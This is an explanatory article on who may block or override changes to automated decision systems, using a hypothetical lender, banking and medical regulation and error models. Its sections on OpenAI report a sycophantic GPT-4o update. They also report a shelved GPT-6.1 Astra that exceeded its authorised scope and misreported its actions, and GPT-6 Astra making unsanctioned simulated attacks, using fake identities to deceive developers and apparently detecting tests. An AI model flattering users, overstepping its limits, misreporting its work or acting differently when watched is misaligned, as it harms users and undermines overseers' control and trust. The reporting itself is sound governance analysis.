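# Veto and override rights over changes to automated research and decision systems

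## What it means to block a change and to override a block

Veto and override rights determine who may block a change to an automated system and who may let it go ahead despite an objection. Banks need these rights for models that score loan applicants, and AI developers need them when deciding whether to release a model. An automated system applies the same rule to every case, so a faulty new version can mishandle thousands of cases before anyone notices.

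In a hypothetical example, a consumer lender uses a model to score each applicant and refuses anyone below a cut-off. The model is two years old and losing accuracy, so its builders have retrained it on recent loans. On Friday the validator, a technical reviewer who did not build the model and tests whether it is fit for its use, objects that the retraining data contain very few of the applicants who now come through a new broker. The head of lending wants the new version live by Monday, when an advertising campaign starts.

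The retraining is a *change*, which means any alteration to an automated system that can affect its outputs or its use. This includes first release and any new version, setting, data source or use. Some changes leave the model itself alone. For example, a lender can move the cut-off score, which changes who gets loans but not the model's code. The US deposit insurer and bank supervisor, FDIC (2024), describes this as one of the most common, and often easiest, ways to keep losses on target, in a manual for examiners whose text dates from 2007.

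At this lender the validator holds a *veto*, a standing right to stop a change from going ahead. Friday's objection is a *block*, one use of that veto against one change. In a related idea from political science, *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) calls a person or body a "veto player" if the status quo cannot change without its agreement. At the lender, the block leaves the two-year-old model running, so scoring continues. Models get worse as the economy and the customers change, and the FDIC manual suggests that a scorecard is arguably antiquated on the day it enters service because it rests on long historical data. Blocking the retrained version therefore keeps the old model's known faults in use for longer.

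The head of lending can still make the change on Monday. One way is through an *override*, a decision by someone with authority to let a blocked change go ahead. If the chief risk officer has that authority and uses it, the validator's objection still stands, but a named person has taken responsibility for proceeding anyway.

A *waiver* is written permission, usually with an end date, not to meet a stated requirement. It applies to the rule rather than to the objection. If the lender's policy demands a test on every sales channel, the policy's owner could excuse the broker test until the end of the quarter, and the validator might then have no remaining grounds for the block. A *bypass* is putting a change into use without the required approval or an authorised override, as when an engineer simply loads the new version on Sunday night. The same model is live on Monday morning in all of these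 cases, but they differ in who made the decision and what they knew at the time.

US banking supervisors accept that a business may urgently need a model before it has been validated. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, normally puts validation before first use. When the need is urgent, it advises banks to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely. A temporary safeguard of this kind is a *compensating control*. For example, the invented lender might keep scoring the broker's applicants with the old model until the validator has better data. The guidance is not binding, and it states that non-compliance will not in itself bring supervisory criticism. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover generative or agentic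 AI. A smaller lender therefore has to write its own rule for urgent changes.

### Overriding a block and overriding an output

Lenders already use "override" in a different sense. The Open Risk Manual defines a low-side override as approving an applicant who scored below the cut-off, and a high-side override as refusing an applicant whom the system would accept. Both are *output overrides*, in which a person replaces a single result of the system. Overriding the validator's block affects everyone who applies from Monday on, and authority to override a single result does not imply authority to override the block. A board that reads an override rate of 4% in a quarterly report needs to know which kind of override was counted.

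The EU's AI Act provides for overriding single outputs. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output and to bring the system to a safe halt. Annex III, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. The rules for that annex apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Article 14 concerns a system in use and gives a loan officer no say over whether a retrained version replaces the current one.

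Output overrides can have the same effect as changing the system. If loan officers approve nearly everyone who misses the cut-off by ten points, they have lowered the cut-off without anyone reviewing the change. The FDIC manual treats a high volume of overrides as equivalent to having no cut-off at all, and says the bank can then no longer measure whether the scoring works. It allows for a temporary rise while staff learn to trust a new system. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003) also warns that inconsistent output overrides can amount to unlawful discrimination. One contributor, the housing researcher Dan Immergluck, cites the case of Deposit Guaranty, a lender found to have favoured non-minority applicants when it made exceptions.

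### Who has a say, and what they stand to gain

Compliance staff, including lawyers, know the law and the lender's policies. They would ask whether the broker's customers differ from the rest by race or age and whether the retrained model's scores put them at a disadvantage. Some also work close to individual decisions. Chris Aldridge of Fifth Third Bank told the San Francisco Fed that a weekly committee, which included compliance staff and the manager of the mortgage business, reviewed every mortgage the bank had denied to a minority applicant. Compliance staff are held responsible for breaches but get no credit when a good model goes live a month early, so they have more reason to stop a doubtful change than to hurry a sound one.

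The technical group contains people with opposed jobs. Builders know the data and the code, and they get credit for versions that go live. Validators know where a model breaks, and their reputation depends on finding faults that turn out to be real. The Federal Reserve guidance describes these misaligned incentives as a conflict of interest for banks to manage. Security staff know who can alter the running system, which matters because inappropriate alterations can be used to dodge risk limits or disguise losses, as the FDIC manual notes.

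Executives are the heads of business lines, the chief executive and the board. The head of lending knows what a week's delay costs and probably earns a bonus that depends on loan volume. The board has final responsibility but sees the least of the model. *The Three Lines Model*, a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, points out that board members commonly meet a few times a year while holding other jobs. They therefore depend on what others choose to tell them.

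Many organisations sort these jobs by the "three lines" model explained in the IIA guide, a 2020 revision of the "three lines of defence". First-line roles, such as those of the head of lending and the builders, deliver the product and manage its risks. Second-line roles, such as those of the validator and the compliance staff, provide expertise and challenge on particular risks. The third line is internal audit, which answers to the board and examines whether everyone else's controls work. The lines describe roles, not departments, and one person may combine first- and second-line work. Only internal audit must be independent of management. The guide describes second-line staff who set limits and policies as "in the kitchen making sausages", meaning that they take part in management. Blocking a change seems to be the same kind of work, so an auditor with a veto would end up auditing their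 own decisions.

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) offers a reason not to let the head of lending decide alone. It divides a decision into four steps: initiation, in which someone makes a proposal; ratification, the choice of which proposals go ahead; implementation; and monitoring of the results. A veto over changes gives its holder a share in ratification. Fama and Jensen argue that where the people who initiate and implement decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences, the organisations that survive give ratification and monitoring to somebody else. The head of lending is in this position, since shareholders will bear most of the loss if the new model leads to bad loans.

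The argument weakens in a small firm where a few people hold all the relevant knowledge and also own the business. Fama and Jensen say that combining the steps is efficient in such a firm because the owners bear the losses from their own mistakes. An owner-run lender with three staff could cite this as a reason for not having a validator's veto. But the theory is about protecting owners, so it doesn't cover the harm to applicants whom a bad model wrongly refuses.

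### Two kinds of error

Separating the proposer from the approver guards against self-interest, but honest reviewers also make mistakes. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) set incentives aside to study only those mistakes. Their reviewer approves a good project with probability *p*₁, less than 1, and a bad project with probability *p*₂, greater than 0. The review is of some use as long as *p*₂ is smaller than *p*₁. Any such approval system will sometimes stop a sound change, which *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) calls a Type I error, and sometimes pass a harmful one, a Type II error.

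Suppose staff at the invented lender propose 100 changes a year, of which 90 are sound and 10 harmful. A single reviewer passes a sound change with probability 0.9 and a harmful one with probability 0.2. These figures are as invented as the lender, and real changes do not sort so neatly into two heaps. The expected results for a year are:

| | Goes live | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound changes | 81 | 9 | 90 |
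| Harmful changes | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| All changes | 83 | 17 | 100 |

The reviewer catches eight out of ten harmful changes, but more than half of the blocks (9 of 17) are mistaken because they stop sound changes. A head of lending who complains that the validator's objections are usually wrong could therefore be right. There are nine sound changes for every harmful one, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many mistaken blocks.

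The lender may still be better off with the reviewer. Abolishing the review would let through 9 more sound changes and 8 more harmful ones. The review therefore pays if the average harmful change costs more than nine eighths of what the average sound change earns, leaving aside the expense and delay of the review itself. That condition seems easy to meet for a model that decides thousands of loans.

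Wrongly approving a change is easier to detect than wrongly blocking one. A harmful change that goes live eventually shows up in defaults or complaints, but a sound change that the reviewer blocked never runs, so nobody learns what it would have earned. Credit modellers have the same problem with refused applicants, whose repayments they can't observe. They fill the gap with "reject inferencing", which the FDIC manual describes as making assumptions about how those applicants would have performed. Lenders have no such routine for blocked changes. If reviewers are held responsible only for the errors that can be seen, it is safer for them to block too much.

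Adding a second reviewer reduces one kind of error but increases another. Sah and Stiglitz show that when two reviewers must both approve, fewer bad projects get through, but so do fewer good ones. When either reviewer's approval is enough, both numbers rise. An override right resembles the second arrangement because it gives a rejected change another chance, so it will let through some sound changes and some harmful ones. Sah and Stiglitz also prove that enough fallible reviewers, suitably arranged in layers, could screen projects perfectly, but the cost prevents this.

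### Formal authority and real influence

The table assumes that the reviewer studies every change and that a block holds. Neither is certain. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a subordinate looks for a project to propose, and a boss with formal authority may or may not find out enough to judge it. The boss's expected payoff, before the cost of the effort, is

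*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B*

where *E* is the chance that the boss is informed, *e* the chance that the subordinate is, *B* the value to the boss of the boss's own favourite project, and *α* the fraction of *B* that the boss can expect from the subordinate's favourite. An informed boss picks the best project. An uninformed boss accepts the subordinate's suggestion, for fear of choosing something worse, and real authority passes to the subordinate while the formal right stays where it was. Overload and urgency both make this more likely. If the two people want nearly the same thing, *α* is close to 1 and the boss loses little by it.

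The comparison is loose because a validator can only say yes or no, but the same mechanism applies. Suppose the invented lender's reviewer has time to study only half of the changes and signs the other half unread. Of the 10 harmful changes, 1 of the 5 that the reviewer studies gets through, as do all 5 that go unread. Six harmful changes now go live each year instead of two, although the reviewer's formal veto has not changed. The lender could refuse by default anything the reviewer has not read. That would stop those 5 harmful changes but also about 45 sound ones, and the head of lending would presumably not tolerate it for long.

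Pressure can also make a veto ineffective. *The loneliness of the model risk manager*, a Risk.net column written while banks were debating whether to scrap the previous US guidance, reports that warnings from model risk teams are often filed and rarely lead to urgent action unless a regulator intervenes. In some firms, when a model gives an unwelcome result, managers pressure the model risk team until the result looks better. The column relies on conversations with unnamed practitioners, who have an interest in the matter, and gives no figures for how often this happens. Its account is at least consistent with the supervisors' idea of "effective challenge", which requires a critic to have expertise, independence and enough standing to get changes made.

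Several of the same practitioners said Barclays and JP Morgan take the work more seriously, which they attributed to leaders who are comfortable with quantitative questions. A former head of model risk at a large US bank told Risk.net that banks that do not really believe in independent challenge often choose a chief risk officer from the business side who will make sure that risk does not get in the way. At a bank where the chief risk officer decides on overrides, that appointment could matter more than the wording of the validator's veto.

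## Which changes need approval, and what counts as a ground for blocking them

A reviewer who has time to study only half of the invented lender's 100 changes a year needs a way to choose which ones. Organisations therefore sort changes into tiers, so that a few get a full review and the rest get a lighter check or go straight into use. A *material change* is one large or risky enough to need the full review. Its definition matters as much as the veto, because a validator cannot block a change that nobody sends for review.

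### Rating the model by exposure and purpose

The Federal Reserve guidance starts with a model's materiality, which depends on its exposure and purpose. *Exposure* is how significant the model's output is for the bank's decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio that the model affects. *Purpose* is qualitative, and models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier than other models. If a bank finds a model immaterial, it may need to do little more than keep it on a list, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

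The lender's scoring model decides nearly every application, so it rates high on both counts. A model that forecasts how many staff the call centre needs would rate low, and its builders could presumably retrain it without approval.

Rating each model once takes little work, but the rating is little help in judging a particular change. Friday's retraining and a correction to how the scoring model rounds income both affect the same highly material model, and a lender that fully reviewed every such change would soon overload its validator. The guidance says that validation varies with the frequency and scope of changes, but it doesn't explain how to measure scope. Its definition of a model also excludes deterministic rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A lender could argue that a cut-off score is such a rule, even though moving the cut-off may change who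 gets a loan more than retraining would. The lender's policy should therefore explicitly cover cut-offs.

### Triggers set in numbers

EU law requires measuring the change itself. Some European banks have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models of borrower default. The models produce *risk-weighted exposure amounts*, which are loan balances adjusted for riskiness, and a lower total means the bank needs less capital. A bank therefore gains from any change that makes its loans look safer.

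Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014), a bank needs its supervisor's permission for a model change that cuts the whole group's risk-weighted exposures for credit by at least 1.5%, or cuts those covered by the model by at least 15%. A smaller cut in the risk-weighted exposures covered by the model, of at least 5%, requires at least two months' notice. The regulation also lists types of change that need permission or notice whatever their numerical effect. Banks report all other changes afterwards, at least once a year.

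Suppose the invented lender were a European bank of this kind, with risk-weighted exposures of €1,000 million, of which the personal-loan model covers €200 million. If a change is on none of the lists, its treatment depends on the size of the cut:

| Cut in exposures | Share of the model's €200m | Share of the total €1,000m | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| €8m | 4% | 0.8% | Report it afterwards |
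| €12m | 6% | 1.2% | Give two months' notice |
| €16m | 8% | 1.6% | Obtain permission |

These percentages count only cuts, which makes sense for a supervisor worried that banks hold too little capital. They would be a poor trigger for a lender that also cares about its applicants. Of every 100 applicants, a retrained model might refuse 4 whom the old one would have accepted and accept 4 whom the old one would have refused. The approval rate would stay the same, and capital might too, but 8 applicants would get a different answer. To detect such changes, the lender would do better to count reversed decisions.

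The lists have caused more trouble than the percentages. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts these rules, proposed a revision in March 2026. According to its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026), so many changes counted as material that reviewing them strained supervisors, delayed improvements to banks' models and left less time to investigate emerging risks. Respondents to the EBA's consultation said that approval had sometimes taken several years. The draft keeps all three percentages but shortens the list of changes that need permission regardless of size. Replacing a simple linear model with a neural network would still need permission. Adding a risk factor would usually need only advance notice, unless it fundamentally changed how the model ranks borrowers.

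The EBA considered using percentage thresholds alone to decide which changes are material. It estimated that about 70% of the material changes of the previous three years would then no longer have counted as material. It considered this unwarranted, partly because a fundamental change in how a model ranks borrowers may show its effect only at another stage of the business cycle. Lowering the thresholds to compensate would have caught mostly changes that needed no follow-up. The EBA reviewed a subset of investigations from 2022 to 2024, when many banks were still repairing their models under a special programme, so the figures, though drawn from real cases, may not hold for future changes.

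The draft would also require a bank to give notice before it drops a validation test or lowers a test's pass mark, but the bank could report stricter tests afterwards. A lender of any size could copy that rule. The draft is weaker where it lets each bank define how large a shift in ranking counts as fundamental, because a bank that sets a high threshold will submit fewer changes for permission.

The Commission received the draft on 30 March 2026, according to a cover note in the Council of the European Union's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026). The 2014 lists apply until the Commission adopts a replacement.

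### Approving a class of changes in advance

Some systems change too often for anyone to review each version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has this problem with medical devices whose software improves with retraining, such as programs that read scans. Under a December 2022 law, the FDA can approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan describes without a new submission for each.

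Under the FDA's guidance on plans for modifying AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, manufacturers should provide three documents. The first should describe the intended modifications specifically enough that they can be tested. The second is a protocol for data management, retraining, performance evaluation and delivering updates to users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications. If a retrained version fails the tests in the protocol, the manufacturer should record the failure and keep the version out of use. Changes to the plan itself generally need a new submission.

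In effect, the FDA decides whether to veto a change before it is made. The lender's validator could do the same for monthly retraining, provided the data sources and applicant types stay the same, accuracy does not fall, and no version reverses more than 2% of decisions. The plan would not cover Friday's retraining because of the new broker.

The EBA draft would have a similar effect for one narrow class of change. A bank that recalibrates a model by adding the latest year of data would normally report the change afterwards, but it would have to give advance notice if it added older years. Respondents had asked the EBA to exempt such routine updates altogether, partly because the burden might deter banks from using machine learning. The EBA refused, saying the law requires banks to notify supervisors of every change.

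Advance approval saves the most work when changes are frequent and similar. But the approver has to foresee how a later version might go wrong, and the tests the validator chose beforehand may not measure a fault that appears months later.

### Splitting a change, or calling it minor

The people who propose a change usually decide which tier it belongs to, and they benefit from choosing a low one. In the European example, a cut of €16 million needs permission. If the bank splits the cut into two steps of €8 million, each is about 4% of the model's exposures and 0.8% of the total. Neither step reaches a trigger, so the bank could make the whole change and tell its supervisor at the end of the year.

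The European Commission regulation forbids splitting a change into several smaller ones, and it requires a change to go in the highest tier that might apply when the tier is in doubt. Under the EBA draft, a bank would have to assess modifications of the same nature as one change, even if, for example, it applied a new method first to some types of collateral and later to others. It could split a change that takes more than a year to carry out, provided it notified the supervisor of the plan. The bank's validators would also have to check the tier that the bank chose.

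Combining changes can also hide an effect. Under the draft, banks would assess simultaneous modifications together, so a bank could pair a €16 million cut with an unrelated €9 million increase, and the net cut of €7 million appears to need only a report afterwards. The draft also applies the 1.5% trigger separately to each rating system, meaning a model together with its data and procedures. A change that cut the group's total by 1.4% through each of three systems would reduce it by 4.2% without reaching that trigger, though it might reach others.

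Unapproved changes can accumulate for years. From 2008, Westpac New Zealand was allowed to calculate its capital with its own models as long as the Reserve Bank of New Zealand approved them. An independent review, whose findings the Reserve Bank published in November 2017, found that 17 of the 35 models Westpac was using were unapproved, that it had used another 21 unapproved models since 2008, and that it lacked the systems and controls its permission required. The Reserve Bank raised Westpac's minimum capital ratios by two percentage points until it fixed these problems, and gave it 18 months to do so.

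These were bypasses, but the counts do not show whether staff had split changes into smaller ones, judged them too minor to mention, or never asked for approval. All three would produce the same list, because in each case the people making the change decide whether the approver hears about it.

Accumulation can happen without bad faith. If the lender retrains its model every month and each version reverses 0.9% of decisions, no version reaches a 1% trigger. After a year it may have reversed nearly 11% of decisions, if the changes fall on different applicants. The remedy is to compare each new version with the last one that received full approval, instead of with last month's. The lender could combine this with the methods above in four tiers, where the percentages are again invented:

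| Tier | Which changes | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Full approval | A new data source, type of model, use or group of applicants; or 5% of decisions reversed since the last full approval | Review on every ground for a block |
| Notice | 1% to 5% of decisions reversed; any loosening of a validation test | Ten working days' notice, in which the validator can move the change up a tier |
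| Advance plan | Routine retraining that meets the conditions of an approved plan | The version passes the plan's tests |
| Log | Everything else | An entry in a list that the validator reads monthly |

Changing the cut-off would require either full approval or notice, depending on how many decisions the change reversed. Friday's retraining needs full approval regardless of how many decisions it reverses, because it adds a group of applicants.

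### Grounds for a block

The tier determines who sees a change, but reviewers also need to know what entitles them to stop it. If the policy lists no grounds, a validator could block a version out of dislike for the product, and the head of lending could dismiss a serious objection as a matter of taste. Six grounds cover most of what can go wrong:

| Ground | Who can invoke it | Evidence that the block must cite |
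|---|---|---|
| Legal breach | Compliance staff | The legal provision, and the feature or result that would break it |
| Failed validation | Validator | The test, the data, the result and a pass mark set before the test |
| Unacceptable behaviour in tests | Validator or specialist testers | Examples that another person can reproduce, with their frequency and seriousness |
| Security weakness | Security staff | A working attack or a credible route for one, and what an attacker would gain |
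| Use beyond the approved purpose | Validator, or compliance staff if the new use raises a legal question | The approved purpose set beside the proposed use |
| Missing evidence | Validator | The item on the tier's list that the file lacks |

Compliance staff can block a new version of a model that would break the law, however accurate it is. US lenders, for example, must give a refused applicant the specific reasons for the refusal, so a lender can't lawfully use a version if nobody can extract those reasons from it.

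Failed validation and unacceptable behaviour overlap, but either can occur without the other. A retrained model might pass every test of overall accuracy and still give an applicant a higher score for having missed one more payment. A validator who may cite only failed tests could not block that model.

Security staff can block a new version that gives someone a way to attack the system, even if no attack has succeeded. For example, they can block a version that relies on an income figure that the broker's staff can edit after the lender has checked it. A security officer who only doubts that the new version will be profitable can say so, but cannot block it for that reason.

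Using a model beyond its approved purpose is easy to overlook because the model itself may not change. For example, the lender might start using its personal-loan score to set credit-card limits. The Federal Reserve guidance warns that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk when a bank misapplies it, and recommends further analysis before extending a model to a new use.

Missing evidence is the ground most open to abuse, since a reviewer can always think of one more test, so the lender needs to set the list of documents for each tier in advance. The 2014 EU regulation has such a list for changes that need permission, which includes the reason for the change, its scope, the technical documents, the independent validation report, the numerical effect, proof of internal approval and the model's version history. A validator at the lender who wanted something else would have to get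 it added for future changes, or block the current change on a different ground.

### When the numbers look good and the testers are uneasy

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that had done well in its tests. About a week later, the company explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Among other changes, the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the signal that limited *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter and agree with the user.

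Before the release, most of OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, the small number who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test that measured it. The company released the update because of the positive evaluations and A/B results, a decision it later described as the wrong call. In use, the model endorsed people's doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout.

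OpenAI then said that behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and problems with personality, would now count as grounds for blocking a launch. It also committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measures or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good. It admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, so it too had misjudged a change as minor.

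Staff can apply a fixed threshold quickly, and a head of lending with a campaign starting on Monday can't argue it away. But it finds only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Testers' judgement can find others, though it also raises more false alarms. Suppose the lender's testers feel uneasy about 6 of the 10 harmful changes each year and about 18 of the 90 sound ones. Three quarters of their alarms would be false. If unease alone could stop a change for good, the lender would lose 18 sound changes to catch 6 harmful ones, which is worthwhile only if a harmful change costs more than three times what a sound one earns.

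A short hold does much less harm. If testers can hold a change for a week because they are uneasy about it, the 18 sound changes each go live a week late. During that week, the testers must either find reproducible examples of unacceptable behaviour, which would support a block, or withdraw their objection. A few more days of testing might have been enough to find such examples in GPT-4o, since ordinary users quickly noticed its flattery.

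Reviewers should also be able to use their judgement to block a version that passed every test, but not to excuse one that failed. Letting a failed version go ahead would require an override.

### Dropping GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI had a chance to apply its new approach to behaviour. On the 28th, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

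Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One was about staying within authorised scope, and the other was about reporting the actions it had taken during a task. Jain also said that the model would go beyond what it was asked to do without asking for further directions. The two faults are worse together, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is hard to catch.

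Reviewers can use the previous version as a threshold when nobody can say how much deception is acceptable in absolute terms. How strict that threshold is depends on how well the previous version behaved. GPT-6 Astra set a high standard on at least one test, which gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond what they were authorised to do. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. A successor to Sol that went beyond the target 40% of the time would still have counted as an improvement.

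A model that scores perfectly on its developer's own test may not do so on another. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the findings, which include fake identities that the model created to deceive software developers. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real use. Even so, a lender or AI developer that bases its decision on a single test relies heavily on that test's design.

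Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, but that a private company should not make this decision alone. OpenAI has strong financial reasons to release its best model, and the cancellation came a day before its developer conference. Competitors with the same incentives might be less careful. Jackson also questions OpenAI's record, because its agents had targeted outside organisations and it had been slow to tell the Australian government that they had accessed medical data. Jackson wants regulations under which governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

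The objection is strongest for releases that a company allows. When OpenAI blocks its own model, an outside veto would add nothing. If OpenAI approved a dangerous one, a government veto would give a second chance to stop it, although a second approver also stops or delays some harmless models, as Sah and Stiglitz showed. European supervisors already hold this kind of veto over banks' capital models, and the EBA reports delays there, which suggests that AI developers could face similar delays if too many changes needed permission.

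A veto over public release would also not restrict internal use. Jackson attributes the incidents with outside organisations to OpenAI's failure to secure its models internally, and the company said it would build future versions of GPT-6 from the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra. Whoever blocks a change therefore needs to specify which uses the block covers.

### Who has to prove the case

Often the evidence is too weak to show whether a change is safe. Suppose the lender's retraining data contain only 40 loans to the broker's customers, 2 of which defaulted. The default rate is 5%, but with so few loans the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. If the lender loses money on any group that defaults at more than 8%, these loans could be very profitable or cause heavy losses. The validator can't prove that the new version is unsafe for these loans, and the builders can't prove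 that it is safe, so the decision goes against whichever side has the burden of proof.

European rules put the burden of proof on the bank. Under the EBA draft, a bank that extends a model to new types of loan needs permission unless it can prove that the model's data are representative of those loans. One reason to put the burden on the model's builders is that they are better placed than the validator to collect more data. Another is that the applicants who would suffer from a bad model have no say in the decision.

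The old model isn't proven either. Its builders trained it before the broker arrived, and a strict burden of proof on new versions would spare it the same scrutiny. The validator should therefore run both versions on the same 40 loans. If the old model does clearly worse, keeping it in use for the broker's customers is hard to defend. The burden of proof could also vary by tier. For a change in the log tier, the objector would have to show a problem, while for a change that needs full approval, the proposer would have to show that it has none of the listed problems.

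The proposer also needs to know how much evidence is enough, because no test can rule out every failure. A system that fails 3% of the time would still pass 100 independent trials in a row about one time in twenty. Tests can also change after a decision. On 22 September, after GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) noted in the model's system card, a document on its safety testing, that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations. It also corrected the model's results on another test, HealthBench, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The record of an approval should therefore include the version of each test used and the results.

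### A block notice

People whose change is blocked need to know what would lift the block. "Insufficient data" doesn't tell the builders how much data they need, and it lets the validator ask for more each time they return. In this case 400 loans would probably be enough. If 20 of them ended in default, the rate would again be 5%, but the interval would run from about 3% to 7.6%, below the 8% at which the lender loses money. The builders can't wait a year for new customers to repay or default, but the broker's previous lenders may have older records.

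Having a more senior person review each block on a set date avoids two problems. If a block lapses automatically on a fixed date, the head of lending can wait for it to end. If a block never comes up for review, a sound change can stay blocked because nobody is looking at it.

An appeal is different from an override. The head of lending who appeals is arguing that the validator got the facts wrong or that the ground does not apply. In asking for an override, the head of lending may accept everything in the notice and still want to go ahead. At the invented lender both requests go to the chief risk officer, who may not be able to judge the statistics, so for an appeal the notice brings in a second validator. Friday's notice might read:

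| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Retrained personal-loan scoring model, for applicants from all sales channels |
| Effect of the block | The retrained version may not score live applications. Testing may continue |
| Ground | Missing evidence: the file has no adequate test on the new broker's customers, which full approval requires for a new group of applicants |
| Evidence | 40 loans to the broker's customers, 2 in default. The 95% interval for the default rate is 0.6% to 17%, and the lender loses money above 8% |
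| Condition for lifting | Repayment records for at least 400 of the broker's past customers whom the retrained version would have approved, with the top of the 95% interval below 8%. Alternatively, the builders may resubmit the change without the broker's customers |
| Deadline | The validator replies within two working days of receiving the records or a new submission. If neither arrives within 30 days, the chief risk officer reviews the block, which stays in force meanwhile |
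| Route of appeal | In writing to the chief risk officer, who asks a validator from outside the lender to check the disputed facts and replies with reasons within three working days |
| Issued by | The validator, on Friday, with copies to the builders, the head of lending and the chief risk officer |

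## Dividing the veto among compliance, technical and executive roles

The block notice explains why the validator objects to Friday's retraining. The lender's policy determines whether the objection stops the change. It could make the validator's refusal final, treat it as advice to an executive, require two signatures, or put the change to a committee vote. Regulators of medicines, banks and trading firms have chosen different arrangements.

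### A checker whose refusal is final

The US regulation *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (eCFR, 21 CFR 211.22) requires a drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" every ingredient, container, label and finished drug. The unit must also approve or reject any procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. A production manager who wants to shorten a mixing step may therefore need the unit's approval, much as the head of lending needs the validator's. The regulation gives executives no power to overrule the unit. The unit's authority also covers drugs that another company makes under contract. A lender could likewise extend its validator's veto to a scoring model bought from a supplier.

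The manufacturer must put the unit's responsibilities in writing. FDAnews published an inspection finding that one company's written procedure left out the unit's authority to approve and reject batches. Someone outside the unit had reviewed and approved the manufacturing records for a batch of lidocaine cream and released the batch. The finding doesn't establish that the omission caused the release, but no one could have learned from the procedure whose approval the batch needed.

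A final refusal suits medicines because the unit can usually test a batch against a fixed specification, and the company loses one batch if the rejection is mistaken. A validator often has no such specification, and a mistaken block can keep a sound model out of use for months while the old one continues to produce wrong decisions about applicants. The lender's list of grounds for a block reduces this problem.

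### Advice to an accountable executive

Under the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023), validators should recommend whether to approve a model, and an "approval authority", which may be a committee or one person, should decide. The approver should also make sure that the bank acts on the validators' recommendations for repairs. Validators should have a separate reporting line from the model's developers and owners, and be able to take concerns to the board or its committees. These expectations took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate their capital.

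Each bank should also make a senior manager accountable for the whole framework. This should be the most senior person responsible for the risks from the bank's models, and their formal statement of responsibilities should include this duty. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects personal accountability to make senior managers more engaged. Model owners, developers and users keep their own duties, so a developer who tests a model carelessly is still responsible for that failure.

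The lender's chief risk officer would be the accountable person, and could weigh the validator's worry about the broker's customers against the cost of delaying the campaign. A validator sees little of that cost. But if the validator only advises, rejecting the advice doesn't count as an override, so the lender could truthfully report no overrides all year even if its executives had ignored every warning.

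### Separate powers to start and to stop

A faulty trading algorithm can send thousands of orders before a committee can meet. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which the UK carried over into its own law, therefore gives some staff more power over a running algorithm than over its release. A person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment or substantial update of a trading algorithm. A designated person must also review each material change to the live trading environment, as thoroughly as its size warrants.

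Under the regulation, compliance staff must be told about changes to how the firm's systems function, understand in general terms how the algorithms work, and have enough authority to challenge the staff responsible if trading becomes disorderly or looks like market abuse. The regulation does not require them to approve a new algorithm. Every firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, and compliance staff must have direct access to it or be able at any time to contact someone who does.

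When an automatic limit blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, the risk management function must verify the request to release it and a designated individual must authorise the release. They may do this only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Releasing an order overrides a single output of the system, but a lender could also require two signatures before a blocked change to its system goes live.

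The lender could also copy the power to stop. If compliance staff suspect that a new version is breaking the law, they could return scoring to the previous version while they investigate. This is less drastic than switching off lending, but if the previous version has the same fault, loan officers would have to assess applications by hand.

### A committee with a majority from outside the business

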